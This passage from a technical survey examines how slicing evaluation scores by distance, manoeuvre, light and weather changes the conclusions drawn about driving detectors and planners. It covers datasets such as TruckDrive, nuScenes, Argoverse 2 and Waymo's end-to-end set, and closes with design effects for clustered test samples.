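This rule causes errors at the edges of intervals. Two of *Foundation4D*'s intervals meet at 108 m, and its loosest matching threshold allows the centres of a box and its object to be 4 m apart. Suppose a car is 109 m away and the model places it at 106 m. In the overall score, that is a hit at the 4 m threshold. In the split scores, the box is a false detection in the nearer interval and the car is a miss in the farther one. If objects are spread evenly over intervals 50 m wide, this problem affects at most 8% of matches with a 4 m tolerance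 and at most 24% with a 12 m tolerance.

Code can avoid the problem by matching all the boxes before sorting them into distance bins. Each hit then counts in the bin of the real object, and each false box counts in the bin where the detector placed it. COCO's evaluation code does this for its size groups.

A third option, counting every false box in every bin, is misleading. Suppose a detector finds 10 far cars and outputs 2 false boxes far away and 30 nearby. Its precision on far objects is 83% if the code counts only the far false boxes, but 24% if it counts all of them. Few papers say which rule they use, so readers often can't tell how much false boxes at other distances lowered the score for far objects.

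*Foundation4D*'s results get much worse with distance. For five common classes, including cars and pedestrians, its mAP is 52.2% within 64 m, 40.4% within 108 m and 11.2% from 108 to 200 m. The full evaluation gives 38.0%, close to the score within 108 m. If mAP were a weighted average of the scores within and beyond 108 m, the farther range would have a weight of only about 8%.

### Matching rules for distant objects

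The matching rule in step 3 also affects far scores, because a fixed IoU threshold for boxes in an image is much stricter for small objects. The car in the earlier camera example is 180 pixels wide at 20 m and 18 pixels wide at 200 m. If the detector shifts its box sideways by 3 pixels, the IoU is 0.97 for the near car and 0.71 for the far one. The near box passes all ten of COCO's thresholds and the far box passes five.

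nuScenes matches predicted 3D boxes to true ones by the distance between their centres, as seen from above. It computes AP with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m on this distance and averages the four results. A limit of 4 m allows an error of 8% at 50 m but only 2% at 200 m. This limit is hard to meet with cameras because their depth errors grow with distance.

Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022), in *Far3Det*, proposed limits that grow with the distance $d$ in metres:

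$$\text{linear: } \frac{d}{12.5} \qquad\qquad \text{quadratic: } 0.25 + 0.0125\,d + 0.00125\,d^2$$

Both versions allow 4 m of error at 50 m. At 10 m, the linear version allows 0.8 m and the quadratic version allows 0.5 m. At 80 m, they allow 6.4 m and 9.25 m. The quadratic version follows the way stereo errors grow with distance.

They then compared a lidar detector, CenterPoint, with a camera detector, FCOS3D. These are the AP scores for cars 50 to 80 m away in a cleaned-up part of nuScenes:

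| Matching limit | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| 4 m only | 28.1 | 37.0 |
| Linear | 28.5 | 45.9 |
| Quadratic | 29.1 | 51.7 |

The lidar detector scores higher under the standard rule, but the camera detector scores higher under the other three. The first two rows imply that the camera detector averaged about 3.5 at the three stricter limits, compared with about 16 for lidar. The lidar score hardly changes between 4 m and the looser limits, which suggests that the lidar detector locates cars accurately when it finds them. The camera detector finds more cars but often gets their distance wrong.

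The ranking for cars reverses even with a fixed 4 m limit. For trucks and pedestrians, lidar is ahead with the 4 m limit. With the linear limit, the camera is slightly ahead on trucks, by 13.4 to 12.9, but still slightly behind on pedestrians. So these results don't support a general claim that cameras beat lidar at long range, especially since the nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams.

The same experiments give much stronger evidence for combining the two sensors. MVP uses the camera image to add artificial points to the lidar data before running CenterPoint. With the linear limit, MVP raises the AP for cars within 50 m from 94.9 to 95.9, and for cars at 50 to 80 m from 28.5 to 70.6. The official nuScenes evaluation excludes cars beyond 50 m, so it would leave out nearly all of this improvement.

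The right tolerance depends on how the vehicle uses the box. A truck that needs to start braking can tolerate an error of several metres in the distance to a stopped car, but a sideways error of 3 m could put the car in the wrong lane. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried an elliptical limit, which at 50 m allows 5.7 m forwards or backwards and 2.8 m sideways. The camera's score on far cars fell from 45.9 to 38.8, while lidar's stayed at 28.5. They concluded that the camera detector makes sideways errors too. However, the ellipse is aligned with the vehicle, so if a car is directly to the vehicle's left, an error in its depth counts as a sideways error. Depth errors may therefore account for some of the drop.

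LET-3D-AP, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2022 for camera detectors on Waymo's benchmark, avoids this by sliding the predicted box along the line from the camera until it is as close as possible to the real object, and only then checking the overlap. The match counts only if the original depth error was within a set percentage of the true distance. With a tolerance of 10%, the predicted box for a car 100 m away can be up to 10 m too near or too far, but its direction, size and heading still have to be right. A variant of the score gives less credit as the depth error grows.

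None of these rules can be safely extended to every distance. At 200 m, Gupta and colleagues' linear formula would allow an error of 16 m, and their quadratic formula 53 m. In dense traffic, an error of 53 m is enough to match a box to a different vehicle. A careful far-range evaluation would report scores under at least one strict and one loose limit, since the gap between the scores helps distinguish a detector that misses objects from one that misplaces them.

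### Missing labels beyond 50 m

A detector can also score low at long range because the people who labelled the data missed objects it found. Suppose a far distance bin contains 100 real cars and the detector finds 80 of them without any false boxes. If annotators labelled a random 60 of the 100, about 48 of the detector's boxes will match a label and the other 32 will count as false. Its measured precision will be about 60% instead of 100%.

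Gupta and colleagues inspected 50 random frames from each of several driving datasets and found many unlabelled objects beyond 50 m. Checking every label in nuScenes would have been impractical, so they assumed that a single annotator labels each scene and works consistently, and checked 20 frames from each validation scene. They discarded a scene if any of those frames was missing more than two far labels, which left only 38 of the 150 scenes.

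On these 38 scenes, the camera's AP for cars at 50 to 80 m was 45.9 with the linear limit, compared with 38.0 on the full validation set. Lidar's AP was 28.5, compared with 22.0. Better labels probably explain much of this difference, but the traffic in the 38 scenes may also differ. These scenes make up 25% of the total and contain 48% of the labelled far cars, so they may have better labels, more distant cars, or both.

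The standard nuScenes evaluation also removes labelled objects that contain no lidar points. In the validation set, this removes 10,069 of the 31,727 labelled objects at 50 to 80 m, about a third. Most are hidden behind something else, but Gupta and colleagues judged that 2,655 were in plain view. Excluding these visible objects especially inflates a lidar detector's score, because they are the objects it is most likely to miss. When the team put them back, CenterPoint's AP on far cars fell from 28.5 to 20.5. FCOS3D's also fell, from 45.9 to 35.2, since objects too far away for the lidar are usually tiny in the image too.

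### TruckDrive's 3D detection results

TruckDrive has 3D labels up to 400 m, so it can test detectors well beyond the range of nuScenes. Ghilotti and colleagues trained three 3D detectors on it. Far3D uses cameras, TransFusion-L uses lidar and BEVFusion uses both. The table shows mAP in percent:

| Model | Full range | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far3D | 14.0 | 35.5 | 11.1 | 0.33 |
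| TransFusion-L | 25.2 | 30.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| BEVFusion | 26.5 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

Far3D has the worst overall score of the three models but the best score within 50 m. Choosing by overall score would therefore lead to the wrong model for a truck that only moves slowly around a freight yard. For highway driving, it would be right to avoid Far3D, because it scores almost zero beyond 150 m.

The other two models lose about a quarter to a third of their mAP between the first and second bins, but almost none after that, so distance alone doesn't explain Far3D's collapse. Ghilotti and colleagues point out that limited computing power forces camera models to shrink the 8-megapixel images by a factor of three, which removes much of the detail on distant objects.

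The matching rule probably contributes to Far3D's low score as well. The paper doesn't state how close a predicted 3D box had to be to the true position to count as a match. Under the nuScenes limits, a box 200 m away would need to be within 4 m, but the best depth models on TruckDrive were off by about 20 m on average between 150 and 250 m. A camera detector with errors of that size would score close to zero even if it detected every vehicle. The best 2D detector on TruckDrive has an mAP of 43% in this bin, so the objects are often visible. A score with a looser depth limit would show how much of Far3D's failure comes from missing objects rather than misjudging their distance.

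### A detector that wins overall and loses in every bin

Ghilotti and colleagues also trained four detectors that draw boxes in the image without estimating distance:

| Model | Overall mAP | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Over 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 12.7 | 41.2 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| ViTDet | 27.3 | 58.3 | 51.8 | 33.9 | 3.3 |
| YOLO11x | 28.9 | 36.3 | 29.4 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| DINO | 37.8 | 63.9 | 54.6 | 43.2 | 15.3 |

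YOLO11x scores higher than ViTDet overall (28.9 to 27.3) but lower in all four distance bins, by more than 20 points in the first three. YOLO11x and DETR both average 19.0 over the four bins, yet YOLO11x's overall score is more than twice DETR's. Of the four models, only YOLO11x has an overall score above the average of its bins.

There are several possible explanations:

- **Confidence:** ViTDet may resemble detector A in the invented example, with many false boxes at one distance ranking above correct boxes at another. This would lower its overall score without affecting the bins. But a very large mismatch would be needed to cancel leads of more than 20 points.
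- **Objects outside the bins:** if some labelled objects have no distance, they count towards the overall score but not towards any bin. YOLO11x could be unusually good at those. Rare classes that are missing from some bins could have a similar effect.
- **Evaluation code:** YOLO11x comes with its own evaluation software. If the team used it for the overall score and other code for the bins, the numbers in that row may not be comparable. An error in the table is also possible.

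The paper doesn't discuss the reversal or report the confidences, the scores by class within each bin, or the rule for false boxes, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The team could check the reversal by scoring both models' saved boxes with the same program. If it remained, they could test the first explanation by rescaling each model's confidences separately in each bin, which would change the overall score but not the bin scores.

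In *Telescope*, a later paper from the same company, Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO11x and DINO on TruckDrive again, but not ViTDet. This time YOLO11x beat DINO overall (26.6 to 22.2) and within 50 m (42.1 to 33.5) but lost in the three bins beyond 50 m, an ordinary trade-off between near and far. However, DINO's overall score fell from 37.8 in the first paper to 22.2 in the second, and its score in the 50–150 m bin fell by more than half. Ewen and colleagues used images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so resolution or training may account for the difference. Whatever the cause, comparing a new model in one paper with a score copied from the other would be unreliable.

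The bins in these 2D tests are also less exact than they look. Because lidar doesn't reach the farthest objects, Ewen and colleagues estimated every object's distance from the height of its box, and they say that this follows TruckDrive's method. The formula is

$$d \approx \frac{f H_c}{h}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $h$ is the height of the box in pixels and $H_c$ is an average real height for the class. This has the advantage of giving false boxes a distance too. But the average height for cars is 1.89 m, so a car that is really 1.45 m tall and 200 m away would get a distance of 261 m and land in the farthest bin. For people, the average is only 0.70 m. An adult 1.75 m tall standing 100 m away would get a distance of 40 m and count as a near object. In effect, these bins sort the objects of each class by their size in the image.

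### How Argoverse 2 rewarded giving up on far objects

Argoverse 2, a driving dataset from six US cities, has labels for objects up to about 150 m away. Peri, Li and colleagues (2023) used it in *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* to study how far away a lidar detector should detect objects. They trained versions of PointPillars, which divides the ground into a grid of square cells, with maximum ranges of 50, 100 and 150 m. A longer range needs a larger grid, so they used bigger cells for longer ranges to keep the running time roughly constant.

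They scored the models with the composite detection score (CDS), which multiplies AP by a factor for how accurately the model estimates the position, size and heading of the objects it finds:

| Maximum range | Cell width | 0–50 m | 50–100 m | 100–150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.125 m | 31.5 | no boxes | no boxes |
| 100 m | 0.25 m | 26.9 | 13.1 | no boxes |
| 150 m | 0.5 m | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

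The 100 m model had a higher overall score than the other two, even though that score includes objects up to 150 m away. It misses every object beyond 100 m, but the 150 m model finds few of those and does much worse on nearby objects. A team trying to get the highest score on this benchmark with a PointPillars model would have done best to ignore the farthest third of the range.

Giving the bins equal weight wouldn't have solved this. If each bin without boxes counts as zero, the 100 m model averages 13.3 and the other two average 10.5. To prevent teams from ignoring far objects, a benchmark would have to require a minimum score in each bin or rank the models separately by bin.

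The cell size changed along with the range, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer range alone makes a detector worse. A pedestrian fits into a single 0.5 m cell. The 100 m version was best for CenterPoint too, but the 50 m version was best for a third detector, CBGS. CenterPoint's 100 m version improved when Peri and colleagues ran it out to 150 m without retraining.

They also tried to train specialist models for far objects by removing all the nearby data, but this made the far scores worse. The 100 m model's score between 50 and 100 m fell from 13.1 to 9.6, and the 150 m model's score beyond 100 m fell from 5.3 to 3.6. Training on extra copies of far objects gave even worse scores. Nearby cars apparently help a model learn to recognise distant ones, at least when there are few distant examples.

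The successful approach was to train each model on its full range but use it only for the distances it handled best, taking near boxes from the 50 m model and far boxes from the others. With this approach, PointPillars scored considerably higher overall than any single version but took almost three times as long to run. Running the far models only on every second frame, and assuming that distant objects kept moving at the same speed in between, cut the running time by a third with little loss of accuracy.

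### Far scores in 2026 papers

*SimPB++* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares two camera models on Argoverse 2, Far3D and the team's own earlier SimPB, and the ranking again changes with distance. SimPB has the higher mAP within 150 m overall, by 0.246 to 0.244, but Far3D is slightly ahead in each 30 m band from 60 m to 150 m.

The obvious explanation is that SimPB is better within 60 m, a range for which the paper gives no separate score. SimPB may also rank its boxes more consistently across distances. The evidence for a reversal is weak, and the two models are best treated as tied, because the differences are all small and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

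Tang and colleagues' new model, SimPB++, scores higher than both in every range they tested, with an overall mAP of 0.286. One change, aimed at distant objects, is to crop the parts of the front and rear images where they appear, enlarge them and feed them to the detector as extra views. In a shorter training run, adding these views to the earlier model raised the overall mAP from 0.202 to 0.217.

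Telescope also magnifies distant objects, but within a single image. A small network first looks at a low-resolution copy and estimates where the distant objects are. The method then warps the full image so that this region takes up more pixels and nearby objects take up fewer. Ewen and colleagues tested their detector with and without the warping on TruckDrive (mAP in percent):

| | Overall | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Over 250 m |
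|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without warping | 50.1 | 69.2 | 48.3 | 32.1 | 29.2 |
| With warping | 49.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 33.5 | 32.6 |

The warping leaves the overall score about the same, but it lowers the score by 8 points within 50 m and raises it by 1 to 3 points in each of the other bins. That could suit a truck with other sensors for nearby objects, but not a car in a city. The effect also depends on the matching rule. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the warping raises overall mAP from 75.8 to 80.1, but with a threshold of 0.75 it lowers mAP from 54.5 to 49.4. The detector seems to find more objects with warping but draw less precise boxes around them.

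The paper's main claim is a 76% improvement beyond 250 m, from 18.5 for the best earlier method to 32.6 for Telescope. The detector already scores 29.2 without the warping, so the warping accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The rest comes from a stronger pretrained image model and a better training method.

Some improvements depend as much on the object's class as on its distance. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) combined a lidar detector with two image models trained on very large image collections. They tested it on a private highway dataset with labels up to 230 m, using the nuScenes matching limits. Compared with their lidar-only detector, mAP rose from 86.7 to 87.2 for vehicles, from 82.6 to 88.9 for traffic cones and from 58.4 to 68.7 for people. A score that counted every object equally would hardly change, because it would mostly reflect the vehicles.

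Yang and colleagues report that the gains persist at longer distances, especially for rare classes. They split the results into 0–50, 50–200 and 200–230 m. The middle bin is too wide to show whether the gains are the same at 60 m as at 190 m. They left cyclists out of the breakdown because some bins contained none, so the overall improvement for cyclists, from 74.8 to 79.3, provides no evidence about those distances.

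## Driving behaviour: scores by manoeuvre, light and weather

Open-loop evaluation scores a planner by comparing its predicted path with a human driver's. The predicted path never moves the car, so the planner's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator carries out each decision, so the next input depends on it.

For years, most open-loop papers used nuScenes, and most of nuScenes shows people driving straight ahead. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at 73.9%. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that nearly 70% of the heading angles in the training data are within 0.2 radians (about 11°) of straight ahead. In such cases, a model without any view of the road can predict the next three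 seconds fairly well by assuming that the car keeps its speed and direction.

### Planning without cameras

Zhai and colleagues built AD-MLP, a small neural network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds from 21 numbers. These give the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. AD-MLP has no camera or lidar input, yet its average displacement error was lower than that of VAD-Base, a camera-based planner (0.29 m against 0.37 m). VAD-Base had a lower collision rate (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

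Some of AD-MLP's inputs reveal part of the answer. The past positions come from the same human driver whose next move the model has to predict. The command comes from the future part of the recording. If the car moves more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds, the command is to turn. Adding the command lowered AD-MLP's error from 0.35 to 0.29 m. Camera-based planners often receive this command too.

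Li and colleagues removed the past positions and called the result Ego-MLP. They compared it with two camera-based planners, each with and without data on the car's own motion, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. They also introduced the curb collision rate, which measures how often the predicted path hits the edge of the road.

| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | Displacement error | Collisions | Curb collisions |
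|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD-Base | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

Without the motion data, both camera-based planners have a larger displacement error than the rule that always goes straight. But that rule hits the curb far more often than they do, and Ego-MLP also hits it more often than either planner when all three use the same motion data. The cameras therefore seem to help keep the car on the road, but the displacement error hardly reflects this.

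The curb collision rate also misses some failures. When Li and colleagues gave VAD-Base a speed of zero as input, it predicted almost no movement. Its curb collision rate fell to 1.23%, lower than any in the table, but its displacement error rose to 6.16 m.

The team also added artificial rain to VAD-Base's input images, which cut the accuracy of its road map from 47.0% to 13.0% mAP. The displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.45 m, and the collision rate fell slightly, from 0.33% to 0.29%. Completely blank images gave a displacement error of 0.46 m, while halving the speed that the model received raised the error to 3.19 m. A researcher who split these planning scores by weather could therefore conclude that rain hardly matters, although it made the model's road map much less accurate.

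### Straight driving and turns

Li and colleagues also split some results by command. They used BEV-Planner, their simple camera-based planner, without data on the car's motion. They also trained a second version that had to predict a map of the road as well.

| | Displacement: all | Straight | Turns | Collisions: all | Straight | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without map task | 0.55 m | 0.48 m | 0.81 m | 0.59% | 0.40% | 2.25% |
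| With map task | 0.96 m | 0.97 m | 0.89 m | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.78% |

The map task cuts the collision rate on turns by about two thirds, but raises the average collision rate by half. Turns make up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the extra collisions on straight roads outweigh the improvement, and the map task looks like a mistake if judged by the average alone.

These rates also show how much the verdict depends on the mix. If a share $w$ of the test cases were turns, the two versions would have the same overall collision rate when

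$$0.40\,(1-w) + 2.25\,w = 0.91\,(1-w) + 0.78\,w$$

which gives $w \approx 0.26$. With more turns than that, the version with the map task would have the lower overall rate. Waymo's newer test set, described below, has about 30% turns. At that share, the same rates would give 0.96% without the map task and 0.87% with it.

The reversal applies only to collisions, because the map task slightly increases the displacement error on turns as well. It also rests on few cases. The published percentages are consistent with about 680 turning samples, in which the number of collisions at three seconds falls from about 33 to 14. These samples are only half a second apart, so a single bad turn can account for several collisions. Each row also describes only one trained model.

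Li and colleagues suspect that lane information adds little on a straight road and interferes with learning to plan. They ruled out the starting weights as another explanation. The version with the map task started from weights already trained to predict maps, but when the team started the plain version from the same weights, its collision rate improved to 0.42%.

### Testing on harder scenes

*DriveE2E* (2025) ran AD-MLP in a closed-loop test, using a simulator that recreates real traffic. AD-MLP had a success rate of 1%, compared with 10% for another model, TCP. It also had the largest displacement error in the open-loop test on the same benchmark. *DriveE2E* attributes the contrast with nuScenes to its own benchmark's wider range of driving behaviour, and argues that open-loop tests are still informative if the scenes are hard enough. The comparison covers only five models, but it suggests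 that much of the problem with nuScenes came from its choice of scenes.

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark between the two kinds of test. It draws on nuPlan, a large collection of real driving, and leaves out many scenes in which holding the current speed and direction already works well. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives its size as about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. The model predicts a path for the next four seconds, and a simulated car follows it while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score combines five parts, each between 0 and 1:

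$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its own fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC rewards a safe time margin before any collision, EP progress along the route, and C comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, a path that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is. A planner that always goes straight would score zero on many bends, whereas its displacement error would be only a metre or two. But the other road users can't react, so the test doesn't show what happens after the planner cuts in front of somebody, or how small errors build up over a longer drive.

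Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *WOD-E2E* that filtering an existing dataset isn't enough to test driving in rare situations, because it can only find events that somebody happened to record. Scoring collisions also requires the positions of everything the car might hit, which are hard to define for a flock of birds. And in an emergency, driving partly off the road may be the right thing to do, so a score shouldn't always penalise it.

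Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched millions of miles of recordings, using rules and a language model to find situations such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or an emergency vehicle blocking the way. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, 6,888 miles met the criteria, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what the search found. That leaves about 0.03% of the total, or roughly 4 miles a year for a car that covers 12,000. A model could fail in all of these situations without noticeably changing its average score over ordinary driving.

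The resulting dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, 1,505 of them for testing. Each has one of 11 scenario labels, such as construction, cyclists or debris, so researchers can split the results by type. With an average of only 137 test segments per type, some groups will be small.

### Human ratings instead of one recorded path

The new dataset also replaces the displacement error, which treats the recorded path as the only good one. Suppose human drivers pass an obstacle in the lane 1.5 m to the left half the time and 1.5 m to the right the other half. A planner that always takes the left path is off by either 0 m or 3 m, an average of 1.5 m. A planner that drives straight into the obstacle is always off by 1.5 m, so both get the same average error.

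In Waymo's dataset, trained raters instead score three possible paths for each situation from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable. The evaluation code then compares the model's path with each of these at 3 and 5 seconds:

$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\;0)}$$

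Here $s_{\text{rater}}$ is the raters' score for the path, and $r$ is the model's distance from it divided by the tolerance. At 40 km/h or more, the tolerance at 3 seconds is 1 m sideways and 4 m forwards or backwards, and $r$ uses whichever error is larger relative to its tolerance. The code takes the best match at each time, averages the two results and raises anything below 4 to 4. If the best path has a score of 10 and the model's distance from it is 1.2 times the tolerance at both times, the model gets 6.3. At 1.4 times the tolerance, it gets the minimum of 4.

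Because of this minimum, very different failures can get the same score. In one of the paper's examples, a model turns right where all the rated paths turn left. In another, a model could sensibly stay in its lane or change lanes, but it drives fast between the two. Both get a 4, and a path that hits a pedestrian could not score lower.

In the 2025 results, Poutine had the highest average, 7.99, of the six methods with a detailed report. The other five scored between 7.54 and 7.78. If every result were either 10 or the minimum of 4, Poutine would have scored 4 in about a third of the situations. The real share is probably lower, since many of the best-rated paths scored less than 10, but the average alone isn't enough to calculate it. Poutine was also trained with this score as a reward, so part of its lead may come from learning what the score favours.

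Across 19 submissions, models with a smaller displacement error tended to get somewhat better ratings, but there were clear exceptions. WayNet had one of the smallest errors, 2.8 m, but a much lower rating than most. HMVLM got one of the best ratings despite a larger error than many others.

The nuScenes problem could still recur in a milder form. Raters marked the moment to be tested and were instructed to choose a frame in which the car had already started to react. If the driver is already braking, the car's recent speed hints at the right answer. Running Ego-MLP on the same situations would show how strong that hint is.

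### Hard cases in motion forecasting

Forecasting how other road users will move has a similar imbalance. Most keep moving as they were, so the average error is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts the few who don't.

In 2021, Makansi and colleagues proposed picking out the hard cases with a Kalman filter, a classic tracking method that roughly continues each road user's current motion. The filter predicts worst when somebody brakes, turns or swerves. Selecting cases by one model's errors makes every other model look better by comparison (see "Choosing and finding the slices"), but here the disadvantaged model is a simple filter that nobody proposes as the best forecaster. Two modern models can therefore be compared much more fairly on these cases than on those where either of them did worst.

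### Pedestrian braking in the dark

Real crashes can be split in the same way as test results. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, did this in 2022 for automatic braking systems that detect pedestrians. Cicchino compared vehicles with and without such a system by the number of pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year, and by the ratio of pedestrian crashes to a type of crash that the system couldn't affect. The ratio helps correct for differences in how much and how safely people drive.

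Vehicles with the system had a 25% to 27% lower risk of a pedestrian crash and a 29% to 30% lower risk of one that caused an injury. However, Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning. The data include fewer crashes in these conditions, so Cicchino could have missed a modest benefit.

Unlit and fast roads account for a larger share of pedestrian deaths than of pedestrian crashes, since about three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In a hypothetical case, the system prevents 35% of pedestrian crashes in daylight or under street lights and none on unlit roads at night. If unlit roads at night account for 20% of the crashes but 40% of the deaths, it prevents 28% of the crashes but only 21% of the deaths.

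A 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, found a smaller reduction of 9%. That figure covers frontal crashes with cyclists and others as well as pedestrians, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

In April 2024, NHTSA issued a rule requiring new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians from September 2029. Its pedestrian tests include darkness, with both low and high beams, but the vehicle drives straight at no more than about 40 mph. The tests therefore omit turns and higher speeds, the other two conditions in which Cicchino found weak results. The main US carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

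### Radar at night and in rain

Radar doesn't need light and reaches farther than most lidars, so adding it should help most with distant objects at night. In *aiMotive Dataset*, Matuszka, Barton and colleagues (2022) tested this with 176 scenes from California, Austria and Hungary, labelled up to 200 m. They trained one detector on lidar alone and another on lidar and radar.

The next table gives their AP scores. A box counts as a hit if its IoU, seen from above, is at least 0.3. The full-range scores come from HyperAI's leaderboard page, *3D Object Detection On Aimotive Dataset*. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) quotes the scores beyond 75 m, which are for versions trained for longer.

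| | Full range: lidar | Full range: with radar | Beyond 75 m: lidar | Beyond 75 m: with radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.757 | 0.741 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| Urban | 0.630 | 0.638 | 0.470 | 0.525 |
| Night | 0.754 | 0.766 | 0.464 | 0.550 |
| Rain | 0.568 | 0.517 | not listed | not listed |

At night, radar raises the score by 0.086 beyond 75 m but by only 0.012 over the full range. According to Beuck and colleagues, it barely changes the score beyond 75 m when all conditions are combined. Splitting the scores by light or distance alone would therefore miss most of the improvement.

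The loss from adding radar in rain was measured across all distances and probably comes from nearer objects. Matuszka and colleagues write that beyond 75 m, the detector with radar clearly beat lidar alone everywhere except on highways, so it presumably did so in rain too. In heavy rain, they saw the detector's output blur around the car itself because raindrops reflected the lidar beams. They call their method of combining the sensors naive and say it works especially poorly in heavy rain, so the loss doesn't show that radar itself is harmful there.

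The smaller differences in the table mean little. For highways over the full range, Beuck and colleagues quote scores of 0.755 without radar and 0.769 with it, which is a small gain, but the leaderboard shows a small loss. The two sources may have used different versions of the results.

Even the large gain at night is based on very little data. Of the 25 scenes in the validation set, 21 show clear weather in daytime, which leaves four for night and rain together. The urban gain has a similar weakness. Beuck and colleagues scored a region ahead of the vehicle, and 83% of the daytime cars beyond 50 m in that region come from nine consecutive scenes, about 2.25 minutes of a single drive.

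Beuck and colleagues ran their own tests on the daytime scenes only. In their final model, radar raised the AP for cars beyond 50 m only from 0.448 to 0.451. This fits the weak highway result above but is not evidence for or against the gain at night.

Their data do contain darkness of another kind, because five of the 21 daytime validation scenes pass through tunnels. The camera images there are badly underexposed, and the training data contain no tunnels. These are the APs for cars beyond 50 m:

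| | All scenes | Tunnel scenes | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar alone | 0.458 | 0.461 | 0.458 |
| Lidar, camera and radar | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.456 |

Lidar alone does equally well in both groups, while the model with all three sensors falls behind mainly in the tunnels. This difference suggests that the model relies on its camera even when the image is too dark, so it makes sense to try adding tunnels to the training data before giving up on the camera and radar. Someone who saw only the overall scores might instead conclude that those two sensors are useless at long range.

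## Testing whether a slice effect is real

The tunnel result is based on five recordings, however many cars they contain, and five other tunnels might produce a different one. Before relying on a slice result, researchers need to estimate how much of it could be due to chance.

Suppose a team decides before testing to compare a new detector with an old one on cars more than 100 m away. The test set contains 1,000 labelled boxes for such cars, 50 in each of 20 scenes, where a scene is one continuous recording. On average, the new detector's position error on these cars is 0.6 m smaller than the old one's.

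### Counting independent cases

Many of the 50 boxes in a scene show the same car in successive frames, and all 50 share the same road, weather and light. If a detector does badly on one, it will probably do badly on the others, so they carry less information than 50 boxes from 50 different scenes.

The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variance in the errors that lies between scenes rather than within them. It is 0 if the scene makes no difference and 1 if all the errors in a scene are equal. With $m$ cases in each scene, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor known as the design effect:

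$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$, so the 1,000 boxes give about as much precision as 64 independent ones. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is then about four times what it would be if all 1,000 boxes were independent. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 4 m, the standard error is 0.50 m instead of 0.13 m.

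Labelling more frames of the same scenes hardly increases the effective sample size. With 100 boxes per scene instead of 50, it rises from 64 to 65, and with 20 scenes it can never exceed $20/0.3 \approx 67$. Labelling 40 scenes with 50 boxes each doubles it to 127.

The formula assumes that every scene contributes the same number of cases, which is rarely true of a distance slice. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) replaces $m$ with $\sum m_j^2 / \sum m_j$, where $m_j$ is the number of cases in scene $j$. Suppose one scene, a traffic jam, has 525 of the 1,000 boxes, and the other 19 scenes have 25 each. The average is still 50 boxes per scene, but the replacement for $m$ is 287.5, and the effective sample size falls to about 12.

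The value of $\rho$ varies widely between fields. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, it mostly lies between 0 and 0.20. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average $\rho$ of 0.90. Its design effect is about 40, which widens the interval around an accuracy of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

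The effective sample size of a dataset depends on the statistic being estimated. Noonan found that 1,000 rows from a document collection were worth 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score and 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. Two cases can have similar values but fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so the mean error and $\delta_1$, which uses a threshold, can have different effective sample sizes on the same far pixels.

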